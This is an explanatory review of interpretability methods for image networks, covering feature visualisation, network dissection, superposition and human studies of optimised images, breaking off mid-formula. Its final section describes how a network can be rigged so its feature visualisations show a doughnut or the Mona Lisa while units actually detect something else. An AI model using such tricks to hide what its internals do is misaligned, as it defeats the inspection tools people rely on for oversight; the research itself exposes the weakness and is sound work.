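# Finding human concepts inside vision networks: feature visualisation, network dissection and concept decomposition, from classifiers to image generators

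## Units, concepts and the difference between recognising and generating images

Concept-based interpretability of vision networks is the study of how the internal parts of an image network relate to concepts, which are visual properties that people can name, such as "tree", "striped" or "red". A neural network learns from examples, and training produces millions of numerical weights with no record of which ones matter for trees and which for stripes. Researchers developed the main methods for identifying them when most of the networks under study were classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label. They have since applied the same methods to generators, which produce pictures, but the same measurement can mean something different in a generator.

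### How a classifier turns an image into a label

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one with eight layers, trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that sorts images into 1,000 classes. The input is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each a 7 by 7 grid of weights. The network slides every filter across the image two pixels at a time, and at each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A rule called ReLU sets negative sums to zero, and a pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

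The result is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Each grid is an activation map, and the channel that produces it is a unit. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of 96 maps instead of to pixels, so its units respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. After five such layers, the network passes the remaining 9,216 values to fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every value from the layer before. The last layer gives a probability for each class. Training sets all the weights by comparing the predicted probabilities with the correct label and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

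*A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that first-layer filters in trained networks are reliably oriented edges and pairs of opposing colours. To study higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus took the images that most excited a unit and traced each activation back to the pixels that caused it. Layer 2 units responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer 3 units to textures such as mesh, layer 4 units to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 units to whole objects in varied poses. The top images for one layer 5 unit had little in common, but the traced pixels showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

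Some of these late units match concepts that were not among the network's training labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane". One unit in the last convolutional layer nevertheless located airplanes. On ImageNet photographs, which were not in the training data, a simple threshold on that unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

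### How a generator makes an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained as two competing networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed. In the kitchen-scene model that Bau and colleagues studied, the input is a list of 512 random numbers, and different lists produce different kitchens. Fifteen convolutional layers turn the list into a picture, starting from a 4 by 4 grid and enlarging it in stages to 256 by 256 pixels.

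Each of these layers has units and activation maps, as in a classifier, but the concepts that the units match appear in a different order. In a classifier, units near the input match edges and units near the output match objects. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that hardly any unit in the generator's first layer matched an object class. Many units in the middle layers, 4 to 7, matched objects and parts of objects, while units from layer 10 onwards, closer to the output pixels, matched materials, edges and colours.

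A diffusion model is trained to predict random noise added to real images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it. Each repetition is called a denoising step. Stable Diffusion and related models do this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. *A-STAR* (2023) describes the full sequence: encode the prompt, sample a random latent, run the denoising steps, and decode the final latent into pixels.

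The prompt enters through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the denoising network. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the next step as a lookup. The network computes a query for each position in the image grid, and a key and a value for each word. It compares each query with all the keys, gives the closest matches the largest weights, and adds the weighted mixture of values to that position. The weights for a single word form a map over the grid, and in the examples in *A-STAR* the map for "cat" has its largest weights over the cat.

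The network that performs each step is usually a U-Net or a diffusion transformer, both of which Lu (2026) covers in *Generative Models*. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the grid to a coarse one and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The original Stable Diffusion has a U-Net of about 860 million weights, and *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) tripled that size. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and updates them all together through attention. It has neurons instead of convolutional channels, but a neuron's values, laid out over the patches, also form an activation map. *DiTailed* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and Qwen-Image among the current models. These use a variant called rectified flow, which learns straight paths from noise to image and so needs fewer steps.

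One more piece of machinery complicates any experiment on these models. With classifier-free guidance, the training procedure blanks out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the technique. At each step of generation the model makes both predictions and combines them:

guided prediction = γ × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − γ) × (prediction without prompt)

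At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at γ = 1 the model follows it. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that above 1 the model also moves away from what it would have drawn with no prompt. At γ = 5, for example, it takes five times the prompted prediction and subtracts four times the unprompted one. Anyone who alters a unit during generation must therefore consider both the prompted and unprompted passes. A change to the prompted prediction alone is multiplied by γ in the output, but a change that shifts both predictions equally keeps its original size.

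### Detecting a lamp shade and drawing one

A unit's activation map may overlap closely with the lamp shades in a set of images. In a classifier, such a unit responds to lamp shades already in the photograph. Unit 381 in the kitchen GAN shows the same kind of overlap, but it activates before the image exists. Bau and colleagues point out that it cannot be detecting lamp shades, since its activation is part of the computation that renders them. The same overlap score is thus evidence that a classifier unit detects an object, and that a generator unit may help produce it.

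A middle layer of a generator contains everything that the later layers use to make the picture, so information about an object in the picture, such as a lamp shade, must be somewhere in that layer. *GAN Dissection* therefore examines how the layer encodes an object, and whether a small set of units controls it while the rest make little difference or the information is spread across the whole layer.

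Diffusion models fall between classifiers and GANs. At each denoising step, the network takes a noisy image and returns a slightly less noisy one. A unit that fires where a dog is taking shape may be responding to a dog-like outline already in its input, helping to generate the dog, or both. The early steps, when the input is nearly all noise, resemble a GAN, while the last steps are closer to a classifier.

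### Correlation and intervention

Overlap between a unit and a concept is correlational evidence. In a generator, a unit may fire wherever windows appear without helping to produce them, and the generator may also draw windows when that unit is inactive. Bau and colleagues found that the activation of unit 314 in the kitchen GAN predicted whether a picture would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy. Yet the generator also drew large windows when the unit was inactive, presumably because other units can produce them too.

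To test whether a unit causes a concept to appear, researchers change its activation, leave everything else alone, and compare the outputs. Ablation sets the unit to zero to test whether the concept depends on it, while insertion forces the unit on to test whether that is enough to make the concept appear. In a GAN trained on pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area of trees in the output fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had stood. So those units cause the generator to draw trees, though nearly half the tree area remained without them.

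Researchers can intervene on classifiers too. In VGG-16, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, which rules out the explanation that the removal had broken the whole network. Because a classifier outputs only a list of probabilities, researchers can't see the effect of a removal as they can in a generator's images, which show what vanished, where, and what took its place.

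A classifier can be tested causally in the opposite direction, by changing the image and measuring the unit's response. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the response of the strongest layer 5 unit and the final label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A unit can therefore respond strongly to a nameable feature even when the classification depends mainly on something else.

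### Units with several meanings

All of this assumes that a unit stands for one thing. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described an apparent exception, a unit in the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such units polysemantic. They also found a layer with a clean car detector, which responded to windows above wheels, and saw that the next layer spread the car signal over several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition. Their explanation was that cars and dogs seldom appear together, so the network can save units by storing both in the same ones and still separate them later.

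The superposition hypothesis is that a layer stores more concepts than it has units. The values of a layer's units form a vector, and a concept can be any direction in that vector space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each was rarely active.

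Five features can be represented in two dimensions by directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far ones read −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31 as well, so only the active feature remains. But if two features on either side of a third are active, the inactive middle feature reads 0.62 and the two active ones read only 0.19 each, so superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

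Polysemantic units and superposition are easy to confuse, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against doing so. If a network stores two concepts in two units, but along diagonal directions rather than one per unit, both units respond to both concepts even though there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

The amount of superposition in real vision networks is in dispute again. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread its best-known example, the cat-and-car unit. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he argues that the unit detects a pointed, V-shaped contour and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models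 may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's wider claim that InceptionV1 has over a hundred units for poses shared by cars, dogs and other objects. On this account, a unit's new meanings branch out from an old one, and unrelated concepts rarely share a unit.

Anyone can test the V-shape reading's predictions on new images, which counts in its favour, but it is less obvious how the cat legs fit. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The essay's headline percentages also come from language models, so they provide little evidence about images.

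### Three families of method

Feature visualisation is the oldest of the three families. Zeiler and Fergus trace it to Erhan and colleagues, who in 2009 adjusted the pixels of an image step by step until a chosen unit responded as strongly as possible. Network dissection, which followed in 2017, instead starts with a list of labelled concepts and scores how well each unit's activation map overlaps with them. A year later, *GAN Dissection* applied it to image generators.

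Concept decomposition matches concepts to directions in a network's activation space instead of to single units. Kim and colleagues derived such directions from labelled examples in 2017. Later methods, including ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders, find them without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats all three methods as dictionary learning under different constraints, and prefers sparse autoencoders because they scale best.

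## Making images that excite a unit

Running a large photo collection through a network shows which photographs excite a unit most, but each photograph contains many things at once. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that fires for a lawn mower on grass, where the photograph alone can't show whether the mower or the grass matters. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, builds an image from scratch instead, so anything in it should be there because it raises the unit's activation. The raw images are illegible, though, and every method of making them legible adds something that did not come from the unit.

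### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. It leaves the trained weights alone and changes the image:

1. Choose a unit and fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation, a(x), where x stands for all the pixel values together.
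3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes weight adjustments during training, produces all these numbers in one backward pass.
4. Change every pixel by a small multiple of its gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

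A first-layer unit's activation is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient is the filter's weights, and the image turns into a picture of the filter. The image would also grow brighter without limit, because doubling every pixel doubles the sum. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled it after each step to the average norm (overall size) of the training images. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the image changes, so different random starts could in principle end at different images.

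Erhan and colleagues searched for images that excite a unit in networks trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. On 20 by 20 patches, however, the starts no longer converged, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. A 20 by 20 patch has 400 values, while a colour image for an ImageNet classifier has about 150,000.

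### Choosing what to maximise

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the possible targets using GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The target can be a single position in a unit's activation map, which produces a pattern in one part of the image, or the whole map, which tends to repeat the pattern across the image. They used the whole map for most of their images.

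To visualise a class, one can optimise an image to raise either the class's raw score, called a logit, or its probability. The network converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. A probability can therefore rise because the other scores fall, without the image looking any more like the intended class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report getting better images with logits.

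Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that maximising the logit for "hartebeest" also excites the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, so the image may not show what distinguishes the two. They prefer to maximise the logarithm of the probability. The gradient of the plain probability is multiplied by the probability itself, which is around 0.001 if 1,000 classes start out equally likely, so the first steps barely change the image. Taking the logarithm removes that factor and keeps the comparison with other classes. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried an equivalent trick and saw no improvement over plain probabilities, so the better target may depend on the rest of the set-up.

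The target can also be an entire layer. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), started from a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to. The objective is the sum of the layer's squared activations. For an activation a, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the most active units get the largest push. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the next image looks more like a bird, which excites the bird units further. Low layers produced strokes and ornaments, and high layers covered the sky with animals, because the network's training images were mostly of animals. Google released the code in July 2015, and the technique became famous as DeepDream. Its images show how abstract a layer's features are, but they mix too many units to reveal what any one of them responds to.

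### Why the plain version produces noise

On an ImageNet classifier, the five steps reliably produce a picture that has a high activation but is useless. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune maximised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier, they got coloured static that the network labelled as a bell pepper. The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with alterations that people hardly notice but that change the network's label.

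Part of the explanation is that the search covers all possible images, while training adjusts the network's responses only on photographs, which are a minute fraction of them. The gradient also has a grid pattern, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. For example, a filter 7 pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers the pixels along a row alternately four times and three times. In two dimensions, a pixel therefore contributes to the filter's output at 16, 12 or 9 positions, depending on where it lies, and its gradient is the sum of that many terms. Every optimisation step adds some of this checkerboard to the image. The three researchers add that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

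### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural:

best image = the x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

Each step then follows the gradient of a(x) minus the gradient of R(x). The simplest penalty is the sum of squared pixel values, which discourages extreme brightness. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7, while 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty is therefore much larger for static than for a clean edge, but it isn't zero for the edge, so it softens real edges too.

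Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect and the same drawback. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it smooths within regions but not across sharp boundaries. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints, called regularisers, and obtained clearer images than earlier work.

Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Static depends on exact alignment with the filters, so a change to the pixels that helps at one alignment often fails at the next. Only patterns that excite the unit at every alignment build up. For the images in *Feature Visualization*, each of the 2,560 steps included a shift of up to 16 pixels, a rescaling of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

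### Working with waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (magnitude) and a position (phase). Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran the gradient ascent on these magnitudes and phases instead of on pixels. They scaled the waves so that a step changes broad shapes more than fine detail, and separated the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

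This is preconditioning, a standard technique in optimisation. It doesn't change which images are possible or how strongly each one activates the unit, but it changes the path of the ascent and so can change which peak the ascent reaches. They could not tell whether it only sped up the ascent. Ordinary ascent kept improving the longer it ran, which suggests it was slowly approaching the same peak, but preconditioning reduced the static even with all other regularisers switched off.

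The technique worked on GoogLeNet but failed on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made ten images for each of 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a classifier built on attention between image patches. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images made from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

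MACO fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases. This prevents high-frequency static from accumulating. It does little to make objects harder to recognise, since people identify them mainly from phase. MACO also needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, whereas the Fourier method used about a dozen.

To test whether the images reflected more than the quirks of a single network, Fel and colleagues gave them to six other classifiers. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2, against 20% of the Fourier images. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. Fel and colleagues also compared the images with real photographs using FID, the distance between two sets of images in a classifier's activation space. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. For FlexiViT, another transformer,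 it fell only from 250 with Fourier images to 231 with MACO.

When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's cropping and noise on FlexiViT, the average class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less realistic, with FID worsening from 208 to 325. The most natural-looking image of a class is therefore not the one that excites its unit most. Fixing the magnitude spectrum can also hide what a unit responds to. For example, a unit that responds to fine mesh may need more high-frequency energy than an average photograph contains. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

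### Searching the inputs of a generator

A stronger constraint is to consider only images that a trained generator can produce. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that takes a code of 4,096 numbers. Its training task was to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, with a discriminator pushing it towards realism. To visualise a unit, they start with a code h, generate the image G(h), run that image through the network under study, and backpropagate through both networks to the code. Only the code changes. The objective is

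a(G(h)) − 0.005 × (size of h)

and they also clip each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs.

The results included single, centred table lamps and recognisable birds, whereas earlier methods had scattered fragments across the image. But generators that worked from convolutional-layer codes produced repeated fragments, probably because each number in such a code represents a small region rather than the whole layout.

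Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of this realism comes from the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and altered copies of those 1,000 classes. For one classifier they cut the copied pictures into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator does not impose normal layout, colour and sharpness on every unit's images.

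That is good evidence for three conspicuous properties that the experimenters knew to look for, but weaker evidence for incidental content. Nguyen and colleagues take grass in a synthesised lawn-mower image as a sign that the unit has learned the context, but their generator also learned from ImageNet and could have supplied the grass. *Inceptionism* provides clearer evidence. Its images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, although they were constrained only to have natural-image statistics, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. That constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier.

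The generator also made worse images for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Even for CaffeNet's own hidden units, it produced poor human and animal faces. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable it was, so they chose their settings by picking the best-looking results.

A separate test can settle how to interpret these images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced images of branches with no birds. When the network was given a real photograph with the bird edited out, its caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that it had learned to associate branches with birds.

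### The penalty as a prior over images

These constraints have a common interpretation in probability. Let p(x) be the probability that an image x occurs at all, and p(y|x) the probability that the network assigns to class y given that image. The joint probability is their product, and its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

This has the same form as a(x) − R(x), with the penalty in place of −log p(x). A penalty is therefore a prior, an assumption about which images are likely before taking the unit's response into account. With no penalty, static is as likely as a photograph. The squared-pixel penalty corresponds to a bell curve around the average image, and each step shrinks the picture slightly towards that average before adding the gradient. The correspondence between penalty and prior is exact only when the first term is a log-probability, which is another reason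 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune prefer that target to raw activations. They also show that adding a little random noise at each step turns the search for one best image into approximate sampling, which gives more varied pictures.

A detail in the image is evidence about the unit only to the extent that the prior could not have supplied it.

| Constraint | Images it favours | Effect that does not come from the unit |
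|---|---|---|
| Squared-pixel penalty | Low contrast | Muted colours |
| Total variation or blurring | Smooth | Softened edges and lost texture |
| Random shifts and rotations | Patterns that survive small movements | Hides sensitivity to exact position or angle |
| Fourier scaling | None excluded, but broad shapes form first | Possible bias towards large shapes |
| Fixed magnitudes (MACO) | The average frequencies of ImageNet | The same amount of fine detail in every image |
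| Trained generator | Whatever the generator can draw | Realistic colour and layout, possibly whole background objects |

### Several images for one unit, several units in one image

A single optimised image can mislead even when every detail in it comes from the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a GoogLeNet unit whose image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then optimised several images together and added a diversity term to the objective. The term penalises images for having similar patterns of which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image this happens. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Consistent with this, the unit also fired for a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

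The same technique revealed several kinds of ball for one unit, and cats, foxes and cars for the unit that *Zoom In* later made the standard example of polysemanticity. However, pushing the images to differ can also introduce unrelated details such as eyes. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argue that the whole set of images that strongly excite a unit describes it better than the single image that excites it most. They found that earlier methods, which relied on varied starting points or random sampling, understated the variety of these images even for fairly low-level units.

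Optimisation can also target two units at once. Maximising the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. Nguyen and colleagues found that maximising a plain sum often excites mainly the easier unit, so "bell pepper" plus "candle" can yield only a pepper. When they added a penalty on the difference between the two activations, "castle" plus "candle" produced a castle on fire.

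The method can also target any weighted sum of units, which is a direction in activation space. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often gave interpretable images, though less often than single units did. Researchers now use the method on directions found by concept decomposition. Fel and colleagues applied MACO to concepts from CRAFT, and *SALVE* (2025) visualises sparse autoencoder features with squared-pixel and total variation penalties plus random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises such features inside diffusion models, where the optimised image must also have the right amount of noise for the denoising step under study.

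### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent change is to stop maximising activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from reference images, which are photographs of the class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that excite it most. It records the values of each channel in a few layers, sorts them from lowest to highest, and averages the sorted values across the references. It then adjusts the new image until its own sorted values match these averages. An image covered in dogs' eyes would not match, because it produces many more high values in an eye-detecting channel than a real photograph does.

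For hidden units, VITAL also weights each value by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit's activation. Grass may excite many channels in animal photographs, but if the target unit detects ears, the grass gets little weight and mostly disappears from the generated image.

To measure recognisability, Görgün and colleagues asked CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to name the class. These are its first-choice accuracies on images made from two classifiers:

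| Images shown to CLIP | ResNet50 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics | 29.9% | not tested |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| Fourier method | 6.7% | 1.7% |

VITAL also did better in a study with 58 people. It takes about 40 seconds to make an image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and two to three minutes for a hidden unit. Like the other methods, it still fails on complex spatial arrangements.

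VITAL's images are much more legible, but the comparison is biased in its favour because its objective rewards resemblance to the real photographs it uses as references. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this about their FID scores. When VITAL visualises a class unit, it chooses the references by label, so the image may show what photographs of that class have in common, including things the unit ignores. VITAL is therefore closer to searching a dataset than MACO is, and has some of the same ambiguity as the example of the lawn mower on grass.

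MACO's scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In this test, ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 29% of the MACO images made from it. In Fel and colleagues' test, other classifiers recognised 82 to 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2. The two studies used different versions of the network and different image sizes.

Other recent work applies the method to the brain, replacing the classifier with a network that predicts brain responses. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to arrange image descriptions so that those with high activation gather around one point and those with low activation around another. They can then make a new image without step-by-step optimisation, by moving a description towards one of these points and passing the result to a diffusion model.

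They compared their system with BrainACTIV, an earlier diffusion-based method, on seven regions of the visual cortex. Their system was better at lowering predicted activity in all seven regions, but better at raising it in only three and tied in one. Its images were also closer to real ones in every region, as measured by FID. However, the activity figures are a model's predictions, and the diffusion model is as strong a prior as any in this literature. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used no generator, and its images reliably drove responses in the targeted regions when people viewed them in a brain scanner.

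## Whether optimised images explain a unit

An optimised image can be easy to recognise and still give people a poor idea of how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs. Researchers have tested this by showing people optimised images and asking them to predict the unit's responses. The images helped, but never more than ordinary photographs did. Later work suggests this is because networks process optimised images differently from photographs, and because knowing which input activates a unit most reveals little about how it responds to other inputs.

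### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on a classifier's hidden layers. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited one unit of InceptionV1 and nine that excited it least. They then saw two new photographs, one near the top of the unit's range and one near the bottom, and picked the one they thought excited it more. The references were optimised images made with the Fourier method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

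With optimised images, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs they reached 92% and answered almost four seconds faster, while with no references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, they scored 64% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Photographs also led to more correct choices for units that the experimenters had picked because their optimised images looked clear, and people who knew the field did no better than people who didn't.

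So optimised images do contain usable information, but these scores are close to the best case, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes and participants learned the right answer after every trial. Photographs may also have had an unfair advantage as references, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but a participant could still pick the right one without knowing whether a unit detects dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together.

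### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued that the special strength of optimised images is separating what causes a unit to activate from what only correlates with its activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. If a unit detects eyes, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

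The study involved 323 crowdworkers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. Two of the researchers, serving as experts, also did the task under every condition.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
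| None | 60% | 62% |

Among the crowdworkers, only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Even without references, people can do better than chance because the main object in a photograph is often what activates the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63% accuracy, as does choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. People shown optimised images did about four percentage points better than these simple rules.

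Participants who saw optimised images also agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs or no references. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.33 with photographs, 0.28 with no references and 0.14 with optimised images.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that optimised images give people special insight into what causes a unit to activate. They are weaker evidence that optimised images and photographs are equally informative, because the task was hard with any kind of reference. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what activates a unit, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy also varied widely between units, with many near chance and a few well above it. Both experiments used the same network and visualisation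 method.

### A unit that shows one thing and detects another

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's optimised image can be completely unrelated to what the unit detects. They built a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its optimised image. It is the last of six connected units:

- **F** is an existing unit that responds to feathers.
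- **D** is an existing unit that responds to doughnuts.
- **E** is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from feature visualisation.
- **B** = max(0, D − kE), which equals D when E is 0 and is otherwise zero.
- **C** = max(0, F + kE − k), which equals F when E is 1 and is otherwise zero.
- **A** = B + C.

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. E is 1, so B is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8. A therefore outputs 8, the same as F. During feature visualisation E is 0, which makes C zero and B equal to D. The gradient can reach the pixels only through D, the doughnut unit, so gradient ascent produces an image of a doughnut.

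E can easily distinguish optimised images from photographs, because the ascent starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of the ascent, and it classified new examples with 99.49% accuracy. They then attached a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 and shuffled the optimised images of the whole layer. The network's first-choice accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They could also make a unit's optimised image show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the picture.

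Someone inspecting the architecture would notice the first method's photograph detector in the last layer. The second method needs no detector. In one layer of a ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues paired each existing unit with a silent unit and summed the two outputs. The silent unit's filter mixes the original unit's weights with a different pattern that the experimenters choose. Its bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, is so negative that photographs never push the total above zero. For photographs, ReLU therefore sets the silent unit's output to zero, and the network behaves as before.

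Feature visualisation drives activations far higher than photographs do. This overcomes the bias, so the silent unit switches on and its pattern dominates the image. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

### Optimised images in an ordinary network

Most networks haven't been tampered with like this, but both tricks work by sending optimised images along a different path from photographs, which could also happen in a normal network. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in an unmodified Inception-V1. They used the units of the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class, and made ten optimised images for each of ten random classes.

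They passed these images and ordinary photographs through the network and compared the activations in each layer using Spearman correlation. It is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the result so that layers could be compared:

similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

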